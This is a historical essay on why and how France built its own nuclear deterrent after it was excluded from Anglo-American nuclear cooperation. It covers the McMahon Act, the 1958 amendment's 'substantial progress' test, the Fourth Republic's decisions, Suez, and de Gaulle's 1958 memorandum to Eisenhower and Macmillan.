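# France's force de frappe and its exclusion from Anglo-American nuclear cooperation

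## What nuclear arrangement was France shut out of?

The force de frappe, later officially called the force de dissuasion, is France's national nuclear strike force. France built it without the help that the United States gave Britain, and exploded its first bomb in the Algerian Sahara on 13 February 1960. From 1946 American law forbade sharing nuclear weapons knowledge with any other country, and in 1958 Congress relaxed the law on terms that only Britain could meet. President Charles de Gaulle refused American Polaris missiles in January 1963 and took France out of NATO's integrated command in 1966. It is debatable how far the exclusion caused any of this. The question has some relevance today because the United States again controls a technology, advanced AI chips, that its allies want and cannot easily make themselves.

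### Weapons and alliances

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, whose atoms split when neutrons strike them and release enough new neutrons to keep the splitting going. One such material is uranium-235, which makes up less than one per cent of natural uranium. Raising that share, called enrichment, requires an enormous plant. The other is plutonium, which hardly exists in nature. A reactor has to make it from ordinary uranium, and chemists then extract it from the used fuel. For a country starting from nothing, producing fissile material is usually the slowest and most expensive part of building a bomb, and an ally willing to sell the material can save it years.

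A delivery system is the bomber, missile or missile-carrying submarine that takes a warhead to its target. American law treated delivery systems separately from warheads, so the United States could sell an ally the aircraft or missile without the warhead.

That distinction mattered a good deal inside NATO, the alliance founded in 1949. The United States practised extended deterrence, promising to use its nuclear weapons to defend its allies. Most members also placed forces in NATO's integrated command, a standing military structure under an American supreme commander in Europe. In December 1957 the NATO governments agreed to stockpile American warheads in Europe for allied forces to use in war. American troops would keep custody, or physical control, of the warheads, so the arrangement gave allies no bombs of their own. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on nuclear sharing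 in 1960, the French would not accept the plan, or American weapons for any forces on French soil, unless France had primary control.

### French physicists in the wartime project

France was one of the early leaders in nuclear research. In the spring of 1939, Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris was among the first to show that a splitting uranium atom releases several neutrons, which makes a chain reaction possible. In early May, Joliot-Curie, Hans Halban, Lew Kowarski and Francis Perrin secretly registered three patents, including the first ever on the uranium chain reaction and one on a way of improving explosive charges. Jeffrey Richelson, in *U.S. Intelligence and the French Nuclear Weapons Program*, traces French interest in nuclear weapons to 1939.

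When Germany overran France in 1940, Halban and Kowarski escaped to England with nearly all the world's heavy water, a liquid that slows neutrons and allows a reactor to run on natural uranium. Joliot-Curie stayed in Paris. Halban and Kowarski continued their experiments at Cambridge, and around the end of 1942 the British moved the work to Montreal, where Halban directed an Anglo-Canadian laboratory. Pierre Auger, Jules Guéron and the chemist Bertrand Goldschmidt joined him there. Goldschmidt had spent some months of 1942 in Chicago, in the laboratory where Glenn Seaborg was working out how to extract plutonium.

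The French group as a whole got no closer to the bomb project than Montreal. The Americans were building the bomb, and early in 1943 they cut back what they told even the British and Canadians. Churchill and Roosevelt repaired relations at Quebec that August. Their agreement merged the British project into the American one and forbade either government to share information about the work with third parties without the other's consent. That restriction applied to France, which at that point had no government that Washington recognised.

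American officials also had more specific objections. Halban and Kowarski had brought French patent claims with them to England, and the British had promised them certain French rights after the war. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, complained that nobody had mentioned those promises at Quebec. He was more worried about Joliot-Curie, who had joined the Communist Party during the occupation. When Halban went to liberated Paris to see Joliot-Curie in November 1944, with British approval, Groves regarded the visit as a leak. Roosevelt distrusted de Gaulle and withheld recognition from his provisional government until October 1944. Churchill also opposed telling de Gaulle anything about the project.

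De Gaulle already knew that an atomic bomb was coming. Guéron had arranged with Auger and Goldschmidt to tell him, and did so in a few minutes alone with him when de Gaulle passed through Ottawa in July 1944.

### From personal distrust to statute

Martins (2016), in *Deterrence*, dates the founding of the CEA, the French atomic energy agency, to a decision of the Council of Ministers on 18 October 1945, ten weeks after Hiroshima. De Gaulle's government made it responsible for nuclear work in science, industry and national defence. Joliot-Curie led the scientific work, and several of the Montreal veterans returned to France to work under him. The government dismissed him in 1950 over his communist politics. This removed one wartime objection to cooperating with France, but it made little difference because the United States had by then made nuclear secrecy law.

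The law was the U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, usually called the McMahon Act after the senator who sponsored it. Its best-known sentence, despite its reputation, covered only industrial uses of atomic energy, on which "there shall be no exchange of information with other nations" until Congress declared that effective international safeguards were in place. The act covered weapons separately, under the category of restricted data, which included "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons" as well as data on producing fissile material and using it for power. Anyone who passed on such data with reason to believe that it would give an advantage "to any foreign nation" faced up to ten years in prison. The maximum was twenty years for those who intended to give that advantage, and anyone who passed the data on to injure the United States could face death.

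The phrase "any foreign nation" included allies. Congress also forbade the new Atomic Energy Commission to supply fissile material to any foreign government. Only a later treaty approved by the Senate or a later agreement approved by Congress would override the Act.

Britain had more to lose by this than France did. Its scientists had worked on the American bomb, and Roosevelt had promised Churchill in a 1944 paper that the partnership would continue after the war. The American copy of that paper had gone missing by June 1945. Britain started again on its own and tested a bomb in Australia in October 1952. Some cooperation continued under an arrangement of January 1948, which did not include France. The United States shared limited technical information with Britain and Canada, and in return gained access to Congolese uranium ore stored in Lancashire.

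Congress then gradually loosened the rules. Public Law 235 (1951) allowed the United States to share certain restricted data with other nations, subject to a presidential determination and notice to Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The larger change came with the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, whose first section declares atomic energy useful for peaceful as well as military purposes. The Defense Department could now give allied officers the information they needed to plan, train and assess an enemy's capabilities. They could learn a weapon's size, weight and effects, but not how it worked inside. Britain, Canada and NATO each made information agreements on this basis in 1955, and France received its share through NATO.

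### The 1958 amendment

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and Americans began to doubt that they were ahead. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, was anxious to mend relations with the United States after the Suez crisis, and within a week he wrote to President Dwight Eisenhower to propose that the two countries pool their resources. On 8 November Britain carried out its first fully successful hydrogen bomb test.

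When Eisenhower met congressional leaders on 3 December, he pressed for more freedom to cooperate with all the NATO allies, not just Britain. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, was uneasy about how a special deal with Britain would affect relations with the others. Congress narrowed the proposal. At hearings in January 1958, members of the Joint Committee questioned officials sharply about the spread of nuclear weapons, and the bill that the House passed in June confined weapons data to countries that already knew a good deal about making them.

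Eisenhower signed the resulting law, the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 85-479* (1958), on 2 July. Its central clause lets the United States exchange restricted data on atomic weapons with another nation on two conditions. The exchange must be necessary to improve that nation's "atomic weapon design, development, or fabrication capability", and the nation must have "made substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons". Congress applied the second condition, the substantial progress test, to weapons data, non-nuclear parts of weapons (such as casings, fuses and electronics) and fissile material for use in weapons.

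Other kinds of help did not depend on the test. An ally with no bomb could still receive planning and training data, information on making its aircraft and missiles compatible with American warheads, and even a military reactor with its fuel. It could also receive non-nuclear parts of a weapons system, such as equipment for the aircraft, but only if the transfer would "not contribute significantly" to its ability to make a bomb. Congress thus set opposite conditions in the same statute, allowing help to an ordinary ally if it did little for that ally's weapons design, but allowing design help to an advanced ally only if it improved that ally's design.

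Every ally also had to meet other conditions. The President had to find that the cooperation would promote American security without unreasonable risk, the ally had to be making a substantial contribution to the common defence, and the two governments needed a formal agreement. Congress then had sixty days to block it by resolution, cut to thirty for the session then under way. Congress also kept the general ban on transferring atomic weapons, so even Britain could not buy a finished one.

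### What Britain received

The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July 1958, the day after Eisenhower signed the law, and the agreement took effect on 4 August. The White House's *Letter to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2024), which sent Congress an amendment to make the agreement indefinite, lists the ordinary military categories at the start of Article II as defence plans, training, the assessment of enemy capabilities and compatible delivery systems. Other allies would get almost word for word the same categories. Britain's privilege was in the provisions that followed, which covered weapon design, reactors and eventually materials.

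The two countries exchanged design information quickly. At meetings in Washington on 27 and 28 August, the Americans disclosed the details of nine of their weapons and the British seven of theirs. A second meeting followed in September at Sandia, one of the American weapons laboratories. John Corner, a British weapons scientist, reckoned that his side had gained two years of knowledge. The Atomic Energy Commission told the Joint Committee that some British advances would be useful to the United States, but Britain gained more. For example, a British version of an American warhead cut the cost of one type of British hydrogen bomb from £1.2 million to £500,000.

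The agreement also provided for the sale of one complete submarine propulsion plant, with ten years' supply of enriched uranium to run it. The agreement did not at first cover components or materials for weapons. An amendment of 7 May 1959 added the non-nuclear parts of weapons, along with plutonium, highly enriched uranium and tritium, a form of hydrogen used in thermonuclear weapons. Over the next twenty years Britain sent the United States about 5.4 tonnes of plutonium and received 7.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 6.7 kilograms of tritium in exchange. Much of that uranium went into submarine reactors.

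France signed a nuclear agreement with the United States on the same day in May 1959. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the agreement records that France was to buy a fixed quantity of enriched uranium for a land-based prototype submarine reactor. France would have to design the propulsion plant itself, whereas Britain got a complete one. The substantial progress test did not apply to military reactors, so it did not prevent the United States from selling France a complete plant too.

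### How a general rule admitted one country

The 1958 eligibility test named no country, but in July 1958 Britain was the only country besides the United States and the Soviet Union that had exploded a nuclear weapon. France had a weapons programme but had not yet built a bomb. The CIA's *The French Nuclear Weapons Program* dated the start of French weapons-related research to about 1954, and the agency's analysts were still estimating when France might carry out its first test.

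A successful test would not have been enough. The Joint Committee had explained in 1958 that "substantial progress" meant far more than theoretical knowledge or a few explosions. A country had to be able to make a variety of weapons by itself, with its own laboratories, factories and testing station. This closely described Britain in 1958, and it is hard to believe the members had any other ally in mind, though they were also genuinely worried about creating new nuclear powers. The French were right to see the amendment, as Martins reports they did, both as a favour to Britain and as a sign that Washington wanted no more nuclear states.

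In July 1959 Paul-Henri Spaak, NATO's secretary general, wrote that he understood the United States was ready to treat France like Britain in military nuclear matters. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in France* (1959) called this "entirely incorrect" and likely to give de Gaulle "dangerously inaccurate ideas". It noted that the Joint Committee had reaffirmed its strict definition days earlier.

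A French official who read the statute in 1958 would have concluded that France had to build its own bomb before it could get American help. Some evidently did. After France's first two explosions, Pierre Couture, the head of the CEA's administration, asked John McCone, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, how they affected France's standing under the statute's test. The State Department's *Despatch From the Embassy in France to the Department of State* reports that he also asked whether the Americans would like to send a mission to inspect French "progress".

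France's nuclear tests did not move it into a higher category of nuclear cooperation with the United States. In July 1961, seventeen months after the first test, the two countries signed a defence agreement that ruled out any transfer of atomic weapons, their non-nuclear parts or fissile material. President John F. Kennedy's message to Congress, printed in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Agreement for Cooperation for Mutual Defense Purposes with the Republic of France* (1961), described the agreement as essentially the same as those already made with other NATO allies. West Germany, the Netherlands, Turkey and Greece, none of which had a bomb, had signed theirs in 1959.

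The table gives the position at the end of 1958, before those agreements and before the British amendment of 1959.

| Kind of help | Britain | France | Other NATO allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and training data | Yes | Yes, through NATO | Yes, through NATO |
| Weapon design data | Yes, from August 1958 | No: failed the test | No: failed the test |
| Non-nuclear parts of weapons | Eligible, but not in the treaty until 1959 | No: failed the test | No: failed the test |
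| Fissile material for weapons | Eligible, but not in the treaty until 1959 | No: failed the test | No: failed the test |
| Submarine reactor and fuel | One complete plant, with fuel for ten years | Test did not apply; no agreement yet | Test did not apply; no agreement yet |
| American warheads for wartime use, in American custody | Yes | On offer under the 1957 NATO plan; France wanted control | On offer under the 1957 NATO plan |
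| Finished weapons to own | No | No | No |

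## When and why did France decide to build a bomb?

When Britain and the United States signed the Mutual Defence Agreement in July 1958, France already had one plutonium-producing reactor running and two more nearing completion or under construction. It also had a secret weapons office inside the CEA, a test site in the Sahara and an order to be ready to explode a bomb from early 1960. This was the work of the Fourth Republic, the parliamentary regime that ran France from late 1946 to 1958 and had more than twenty governments. De Gaulle had resigned in January 1946 and did not return to office until June 1958. France's decision to build a bomb is hard to date because ministers made it in stages and some preferred not to say what they were doing.

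### The plutonium plan of 1952

In July 1952 the National Assembly approved a five-year plan for atomic energy, with a budget of 38 billion francs. Félix Gaillard, a young minister in the prime minister's office, had promoted the plan. Goldschmidt, the chemist from the Montreal laboratory, had interested him in nuclear questions in 1949. The plan provided for two reactors that used natural uranium as fuel and graphite to slow the neutrons. The CEA built them at Marcoule in the Rhône valley, and a third followed.

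A reactor of this kind makes plutonium whatever its purpose, so the plan did not commit France to a bomb. CEA/DAM (2025), the history published by the CEA's own weapons division, describes the early work as a common basis for civil and military uses, and 1952 as too soon to announce a military purpose. The historian Soutou (2011), however, in *La France et la non-prolifération nucléaire*, sees obvious ulterior military motives in the plan. It aimed to produce more than 50 kilograms of plutonium a year, and a bomb takes between five and ten. Operators could also change the fuel while the reactors were running, so they could remove it after a short time. Plutonium left too long in a reactor accumulates plutonium-240, an isotope that makes it less suitable for weapons. In 1959 the CIA also saw the plan as a sign of a general intention to develop nuclear weapons, and treated Marcoule's electricity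 as a by-product.

The deputies who voted for the plan knew about the military possibility, because the Communists proposed an amendment forbidding France to make nuclear weapons. Gaillard answered on 3 July that it would be strange for France to refuse on principle even the possibility of making weapons of mass destruction for its own defence when so many countries on both sides of the Iron Curtain were making them. The Assembly rejected the amendment by a large majority, which kept the option of a bomb open without approving one.

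France had meanwhile signed the European Defence Community treaty, which would have ruled out a French bomb in practice. The treaty planned a common army that would include West German troops. Its members wanted to keep West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons, and since the treaty rested on equal rights, France had to accept the same restrictions. No member could produce more than 500 grams of plutonium a year, about a hundredth of what Marcoule was supposed to make. Pierre Guillaumat, who ran the CEA's administration from 1951 to 1958, fought the restriction within the government. De Gaulle, who was outside it, told journalists in April 1954 that the treaty would bar France from nuclear weapons and that France too should be an atomic power. The Assembly rejected the treaty on 30 August 1954. Soutou counts the plutonium limit among the essential reasons, though the least known, while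 the prospect of German rearmament was certainly a more public one.

### What Mendès France decided in December 1954

Pierre Mendès France became prime minister in June 1954, a few weeks after Vietnamese forces defeated the French army at Dien Bien Phu. Military leaders were already pressing for a bomb. General Paul Ely, the chief of the general staff, had told his minister in March that nuclear weapons now determined which countries counted as great powers. NATO was also adopting the American "New Look", a strategy that relied on nuclear weapons from the start of a war. According to Soutou, the French Defence Committee concluded on 10 September 1954 that France would be "totally marginalised" without its own nuclear weapon. He gave this account at a 2024 conference, and it appears in the proceedings, the CEA and Fondation Charles de Gaulle's *La dissuasion nucléaire française depuis De Gaulle*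 (2025).

That autumn Mendès France set up a Committee on Nuclear Explosives under General Jean Crépin. On 24 December the committee gave Mendès France a plan drafted by the physicist Yves Rocard for the CEA and the engineer Paul Chanson for the armed forces. They wanted two large reactors that could make 70 to 80 kilograms of plutonium a year, a weapons team inside the CEA, a test centre in the Sahara and a permanent network for detecting nuclear tests.

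Two days later Mendès France called ministers and senior officials to the foreign ministry. According to Segers's *Zwischen Pax Americana und Pakt Atomica*, he told them that the world was divided between the atomic powers and the others, and that France should become an atomic power as soon as possible. He also mentioned the advantage this would give France over West Germany, which had just renounced making nuclear weapons under the Paris agreements. The meeting's conclusions were that the government must decide to launch programmes for nuclear weapons and nuclear submarines, that the decision on weapons would stay secret, and that the defence minister would put a draft decision to the Council of Ministers. Secrecy would have been hard to keep once the draft went to the full cabinet. The draft was never adopted, because the Assembly brought down Mendès France's government in early February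 1955.

Historians therefore disagree about what the meeting decided. Segers finds no final decision. CEA/DAM agrees that there was no formal one, but notes that on 29 December the CEA acquired a Bureau d'études générales (General Studies Office) to design and make a bomb. Soutou describes the outcome as a decision to start a technical process that could lead to a bomb. He adds that attendees told him everyone present understood they were choosing the weapon.

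Segers is right on the narrow point, since a text stating that a decision must be taken is not yet a decision. But governments do not usually create an office to design a bomb unless they intend to have one. The sources also require some caution. The words that Segers attributes to Mendès France come from a book by Goldschmidt, whom Vaïsse, in *L'historiographie française relative au nucléaire*, calls a pioneer of the subject, perhaps its founder. Goldschmidt was also a CEA insider, and the CEA has some interest in showing that it had a political mandate from the beginning. Mendès France probably approved the start of weapons work, while leaving himself or a successor free to stop it.

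### The officials and officers who carried on

Edgar Faure, who succeeded Pierre Mendès France as prime minister, spoke publicly against the military use of atomic energy, but the CEA carried on. It answered directly to the prime minister's office and had unusual administrative and financial freedom, which allowed it to keep to the same policy as governments changed, according to Pierre Billaud. He had joined the CEA's General Studies Office in its first year, when it had five employees. Guillaumat put Colonel Albert Buchalet, whom he knew from the Free French intelligence service, in charge of the office. In 1955 the office acquired an estate with a small château at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris. The French secret service helped to pay for the estate and supplied a cover story.

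Faure's government paid for military atomic work that Faure disowned in public. His minister for atomic affairs, Gaston Palewski, and his defence minister, General Pierre Koenig, were both Gaullists who wanted the bomb. On 20 May 1955 they signed an agreement between the armed forces and the CEA, which the finance ministry also signed. It provided for the third Marcoule reactor, a plutonium plant and a nuclear-powered vessel, and took 20 billion francs from the defence budget. A secret decree of the same day set up a plan for military atomic energy worth 100 billion francs, more than twice the value of the 1952 five-year plan.

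The historian Frédéric Fogacci, in the CEA and Fondation Charles de Gaulle proceedings, calls the Fourth Republic's nuclear policy a kind of non-choice, in which administrators and soldiers, rather than politicians, provided continuity. He thinks the regime was preparing a deterrent without knowing what it was for. That seems fair about strategy, since nobody had worked out how France would use the weapon. But ministers wanted the option clearly enough to approve very large sums for it.

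The CEA also wanted an enrichment plant and had been discussing one with the British, who had the technology. On 4 February 1955, Britain told the French government that the talks were over because the United States had vetoed British nuclear cooperation with France. France's exclusion was therefore already having practical effects more than three years before the Mutual Defence Agreement. The United States was also restricting the quantity and quality of the uranium it exported to France.

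The veto made CEA officials less hostile to Euratom, the proposed European atomic energy community. They had feared that it would take away their influence, but now saw that it might provide partners for an enrichment plant. Faure's cabinet backed Euratom in April 1955, but with a condition that its foreign minister, Antoine Pinay, made clear that September. At a conference in the Netherlands, he privately told Paul-Henri Spaak, Belgium's foreign minister and the chairman of the negotiations, that France would under no circumstances give up military uses of atomic energy to join.

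### Mollet and Suez

Guy Mollet, a Socialist who became prime minister early in 1956, did not want France to become a nuclear power. He was content with an early version of Euratom, under which a member would have needed the others' agreement before starting a bomb programme. Guillaumat opposed this requirement, as he had opposed the plutonium limit. So did Mollet's defence minister, Maurice Bourgès-Maunoury, who lobbied him throughout the year and eventually persuaded him. Bourgès-Maunoury told the Assembly on 10 July 1956 that the bomb was a defensive weapon and that, unless disarmament talks succeeded, France's position obliged it to own the bomb so that it would not have to beg for it.

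Two weeks later Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the Suez Canal. Britain and France secretly arranged with Israel that Israeli troops would invade the Sinai and that British and French forces would then step in, officially to protect the canal but actually to bring down Nasser. Israel attacked on 29 October, and the Anglo-French force landed a week later. The operation went well militarily, but the Soviet Union threatened Paris and London with nuclear reprisals, and the United States, according to CVCE's *The Suez Crisis*, complained that its allies had not consulted it. Washington refused to support the falling pound until Britain agreed to stop. Britain accepted a ceasefire on 6 November, and France could not continue alone.

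For French leaders, the episode cast doubt on extended deterrence. The Soviet Union had threatened Paris while France was in open dispute with the United States, whose nuclear weapons were meant to protect it. Even if the Soviet threat was a bluff, France had no nuclear weapons of its own to answer it with. The crisis also showed that the United States would put pressure on an ally whose interests it did not share. After Egypt, it was natural to ask whether it would do the same in a more serious crisis.

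The Suez crisis was a weak argument for a French bomb. Britain had tested a bomb in 1952, yet it gave way before France did. The United States had put pressure on the pound, which nuclear weapons could not defend. A French bomb in 1956 might have made the Soviet threat less frightening, but it would not have saved the expedition.

The British drew the opposite conclusion from the same events. According to Lobster's *Historical Notes*, they resolved never again to diverge from Washington on strategic questions, whereas the French felt betrayed and decided they could not rely on the Americans to defend European interests. Both reactions make sense, since Britain had a wartime partnership to restore and a working weapons programme to contribute, while France had no such partnership and the Americans had just blocked its enrichment talks with Britain.

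The programme sped up almost at once. On 30 November 1956 Bourgès-Maunoury signed a second agreement between the armed forces and the CEA. The CEA would make a prototype weapon once the government decided on one, carry out test explosions and eventually produce enriched uranium. The armed forces would provide the logistics. A joint committee under the chief of the general staff began coordinating the work in December. The search for a test site also started at the end of the year, and Reggane, in the Algerian Sahara, was chosen in July 1957.

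France won the argument over Euratom as well. In January 1957 Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, gave in to save the Common Market negotiations and accepted that Euratom would not inspect military installations. According to CVCE, a documentation centre on European integration, the humiliation at Suez convinced France that it needed nuclear weapons as soon as possible. But Vaïsse (1992), in *Le choix atomique de la France (1945-1958)*, argues that competition among allies influenced the French choice more than the threat from an enemy, and that the decision became clearer after Suez. The order of events supports him. The weapons office was nearly two years old by the time of Suez, and Bourgès-Maunoury had made the case against depending on others before the crisis began. Suez did not start the programme, though it did a great deal to weaken the remaining opposition, including Mollet's.

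### Gaillard's order

Gaillard became prime minister in November 1957. In a story that Fogacci repeats from Vaïsse, Francis Perrin, the CEA's scientific head, visited him early the next year. Perrin told him he would have to say what he wanted done with the bomb, because in a few months the CEA would deliver it to his courtyard in a wheelbarrow. Perrin's timing was optimistic, but the story illustrates how far the technicians had got ahead of the politicians.

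On 11 April 1958 Gaillard ordered the CEA and the armed forces to prepare for a first series of test explosions, which could begin in the first quarter of 1960 if the government approved. Four days later the Assembly overthrew him in a crisis over North Africa. De Gaulle, who returned as prime minister on 1 June, confirmed the order on 22 July. *The Major Decisions That Led to the French Nuclear Tests* gives a different account, in which Gaillard decided in principle early in 1958 to test a plutonium bomb in 1960, and the first quarter was chosen on 22 July. In both accounts, the programme already had a target year of 1960 when de Gaulle took over.

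Gaillard's order came almost twelve weeks before the Mutual Defence Agreement, so the agreement cannot have caused it. Exclusion may still have been a cause, because the McMahon Act had been in force throughout the programme. Congress was already considering how far to relax the act, and French officials could see the likely outcome. De Gaulle, then prime minister, confirmed the order nineteen days after Britain got its treaty, which had given him one more reason to continue.

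### Partners outside the Anglo-American circle

The Fourth Republic sought partners for its bomb among other countries that the Americans and British had excluded from nuclear cooperation, and it was prepared to give them a remarkable amount.

On 25 October 1956, four days before the attack on Egypt, Mollet's government decided to help Israel build a nuclear reactor at Dimona, in the Negev desert, and a plant for extracting plutonium, which was the most sensitive item. According to Soutou, France evidently agreed to this in return for Israel's part in the Suez plan, about which David Ben-Gurion, the Israeli prime minister, had been very reluctant. The French foreign ministry strongly opposed the deal because it expected trouble with both Washington and Moscow and thought such exports unsuitable for a future nuclear power. But France had also gained technically from working with Israel, which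 had sold it a new process for making heavy water.

The other partners were West Germany and Italy. France and West Germany signed a military protocol in January 1957. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik that autumn, showing that it could build long-range missiles, the three governments made agreements on strategic cooperation that extended to nuclear matters. The best-documented project was a shared uranium enrichment plant. German firms were strong in chemistry and precision machine tools, and West Germany and Italy would have paid part of the cost.

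Soutou admits that nobody knows exactly how far the cooperation was supposed to go, but he is sure that the Germans and Italians would have had some access to the weapons. One possibility was a dual-key system, in which France and the partner would both have to consent before a weapon could be fired. Another was to store the bombs in France and hand them over in a crisis or war. The more cautious participants had a smaller aim and saw the project partly as leverage to persuade the United States to supply nuclear weapons to the Europeans, at a time when Soviet missiles threatened to make the American guarantee less believable.

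French leaders in these years did not yet equate the bomb with complete national independence. In 1957, for example, France agreed to receive American Honest John short-range nuclear rockets within the alliance. De Gaulle disagreed with this view, and in June 1958 he stopped the nuclear talks with West Germany and Italy. Soutou describes this as his first foreign policy decision on returning to power. West Germany remained suspicious of the French programme after the talks ended. Badalassi and Gloriant, in their *Introduction* to a volume on France, Germany and nuclear deterrence, quote Adenauer telling the French ambassador in the early 1960s that he wondered against whom the French bomb was conceived.

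De Gaulle also ordered an end to the cooperation with Israel when he realised how extensive it was, but with less success. France suspended its part in the extraction plant, and in February 1961 the two governments agreed that France would monitor the uranium supplied for Dimona, though the monitoring was slow to start. Soutou infers from the scarce documents that politicians, officials, scientists and firms delayed carrying out the president's orders for years and probably did not tell him everything they were doing. Administrative independence had kept the French bomb programme going through the Fourth Republic, and de Gaulle evidently found it hard to control.

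### What Washington knew

American officials had tried to limit French nuclear knowledge even before the war in Europe ended. Richelson recounts that in April 1945 an American-British unit rushed to seize German scientists, including Werner Heisenberg, and an experimental reactor from an area that French troops were about to control. During 1946 the intelligence section of the wartime bomb project wrote repeated reports on French laboratories and on the search for uranium. One memorandum passed on a rumour that French scientists were willing to sell atomic secrets to a smaller country.

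By the mid-1950s the analysts had more substantial activity to follow, and the U.S. State Department wrote a top-secret memorandum on the weapons programme in February 1956, within weeks of Mollet taking office. They still tended to lag behind events in Paris. A CIA bulletin reported in May 1957 that pressure for a French bomb seemed to be growing, six months after the second agreement between the armed forces and the CEA. Mollet's government had given assurances that France would not seek nuclear weapons if there was an early disarmament agreement. Richelson places the French decision after that government fell in 1957, but the secret agreements show that this date is too late.

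The CIA report of November 1959 also spreads the decision over several years. It finds a general intention in the 1952 plan, places the decision to manufacture weapons after the withdrawal from Suez, and dates the decision to complete and test one to 1958. Each of these corresponds to a real step, so the analysts had the outline about right. They were well informed about large or public projects, such as the reactors at Marcoule and the preparations at Reggane. They admitted to having little information about the bomb's design, and they had never identified the principal scientists.

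The declassified text of the 1959 report also leaves out the military side of the enrichment project, including a possible German or Italian share in French weapons. It says that France offered its Euratom partners a share in a plant, that only the Italians showed interest, with a tentative $20 million, and that France decided in 1958 to build alone. According to the archivists' introduction to *French Nuclear Weapons and Delivery Capabilities* (1968), a later American intelligence estimate, Washington suspected France during the 1960s of helping Israel, years after Mollet's government had agreed to do so. The 1959 report did, however, describe a French test as highly probable, whatever ban the existing nuclear powers might agree on.

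## What did de Gaulle ask of Washington and London, and what was he offered?

De Gaulle received John Foster Dulles in Paris on 5 July 1958, five weeks after returning to power and two days after Britain signed the Mutual Defence Agreement. Over the next two years he asked mainly for a share in deciding when the West would use nuclear weapons, and for control of any American warheads on French soil. He brought up help in building a bomb less often, usually as a grievance, and did not ask for the same treaty as Britain.

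### The meeting with Dulles

Foreign Relations of the United States, the State Department's published series of diplomatic documents, records American officials discussing what Dulles should tell de Gaulle. Donald Quarles, the deputy defence secretary, wanted Dulles to explain that the United States was not trying to prevent a French bomb, but that "our equipping them is a different thing". Dulles expected de Gaulle to ask why he should spend a lot of money on a few inadequate weapons.

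At the meeting, recorded in the same series as *Memorandum of Conversation* (1958), Dulles accepted that Europeans might doubt whether an American president would use nuclear weapons on their behalf. He proposed exploring an arrangement under which NATO would use its nuclear weapons immediately if French or American forces in Europe came under major attack, following plans made in advance and without waiting for a political decision in Washington. French troops would train with the weapons and adapt their equipment to carry them. Dulles also offered help with nuclear propulsion for French submarines. He said that whether to build a bomb was France's own affair, but that it would be wasteful for one NATO country after another to do so.

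De Gaulle replied that France would explode a bomb within some months, but might need 25 years to build a significant force. He had no objection in principle to American weapons, or to American help in making French ones, since either would save money. But the offer "had little interest" for him if the order to fire had to come from the United States or from NATO's American supreme commander. He said France must control the custody and use of all nuclear weapons on its territory, including those of American forces stationed there, with the Americans sharing in that control.

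That evening an American diplomat, Matthew Looram, checked the point with Louis Joxe, the senior official at the French foreign ministry. Joxe confirmed it, although he preferred the phrase "primary responsibility". Looram wrote in another *Memorandum of Conversation* that he told Joxe American law made this absolutely impossible, so there could be no nuclear weapons in France on those terms. Joxe said he understood. He thought the important thing was to make de Gaulle feel that France had a significant role in world strategy, and that the warhead problem could probably be solved after that.

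De Gaulle also told Dulles that NATO covered too small an area and should extend to Africa and the Middle East. He wanted its commands reorganised, and he wanted France, Britain and the United States to cooperate closely at the top, though he saw no need for a treaty. Dulles replied that a minority dominated every society and that the great powers did have special responsibilities, but had to exercise them discreetly. He thought other countries would resent a group formally set up to direct the free world, but he saw no reason why such a group "should not exist in fact".

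The two men also agreed that Western countries would do better to stay out of Lebanon, where the government faced a rebellion. De Gaulle said that if the Americans and British did go in, France would too. Dulles thought a French presence would do harm because of France's ties with Israel and its war in Algeria. Ten days later American marines landed in Lebanon, and British troops then went into Jordan, both without France. In August China began shelling Quemoy, an island held by Taiwan, and the United States massed forces nearby. De Gaulle now had two recent examples of crises in which his allies might start a war without consulting him.

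### The memorandum of September 1958

He cited both in a short paper he sent to Eisenhower and Macmillan on 17 September. The text, in de Gaulle's *Lettre et mémorandum du général de Gaulle au général Eisenhower* (1958), has four numbered points. In the introduction, he complained that the allies shared the risks of Western policy but not the decisions.

De Gaulle's first point was that NATO, confined to the North Atlantic, made little sense when events in Africa or the Middle East directly affected Europe and ships, aircraft and missiles had such long ranges. He added that the allies had in practice left decisions about world defence to Washington because they expected the American atomic monopoly to last, but it had since ended.

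In the second point, de Gaulle proposed a new organisation for world politics and strategy, with France as a direct member. It would make joint decisions on political questions affecting world security. It would also draw up plans for strategic action and, if necessary, carry them out, "notably" for the use of nuclear weapons. Regional commands for the Arctic, the Atlantic, the Pacific and the Indian Ocean would operate under it. De Gaulle did not say whether each member could block the others, but it is hard to see how three governments could jointly decide to use nuclear weapons unless each could refuse.

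In the third point, de Gaulle threatened to make any further development of France's part in NATO depend on getting this organisation, and if necessary to invoke Article 12 of the North Atlantic Treaty, which dealt with revision. Article 12 was a rather weak legal threat, because no member could use it until the treaty had been in force for ten years, in August 1959, and even then the other members only had to consult. The refusal to develop French participation was more serious, because the Americans wanted France to accept missile bases, nuclear stockpiles and a common air defence, and de Gaulle could hold up all three at once.

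The fourth point proposes talks in Washington between the three governments, through their embassies and the Standing Group, a NATO military body on which only those three countries sat.

In the memorandum, de Gaulle does not ask for bomb designs, fissile material or a treaty like Britain's. Foy Kohler's *Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of State for European Affairs*, which reviewed the matter for a new secretary of state in January 1961, suggests a possible reason. According to Kohler, de Gaulle had told Dulles in July to expect three papers, one each on nuclear matters, revising NATO, and the strategy of the three powers. Only the paper on strategy arrived.

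### The tripartite talks

The proposal got a bad reception. *Telegram From the Embassy in Germany to the Department of State*, in Foreign Relations of the United States, reports a conversation between Macmillan and Adenauer that October. Macmillan hoped to persuade de Gaulle to write another letter, to Spaak at NATO, without the idea of a three-power directorate, which the telegram calls unacceptable and explosive. Spaak agreed with de Gaulle's criticism of NATO but not with his solution. In his memoirs, *Combats inachevés* (1969), Spaak says he was convinced that the other members would revolt. He pointed out that Belgium, Portugal and the Netherlands also had colonies, so France, Britain and the United States were not the only allies with interests outside Europe.

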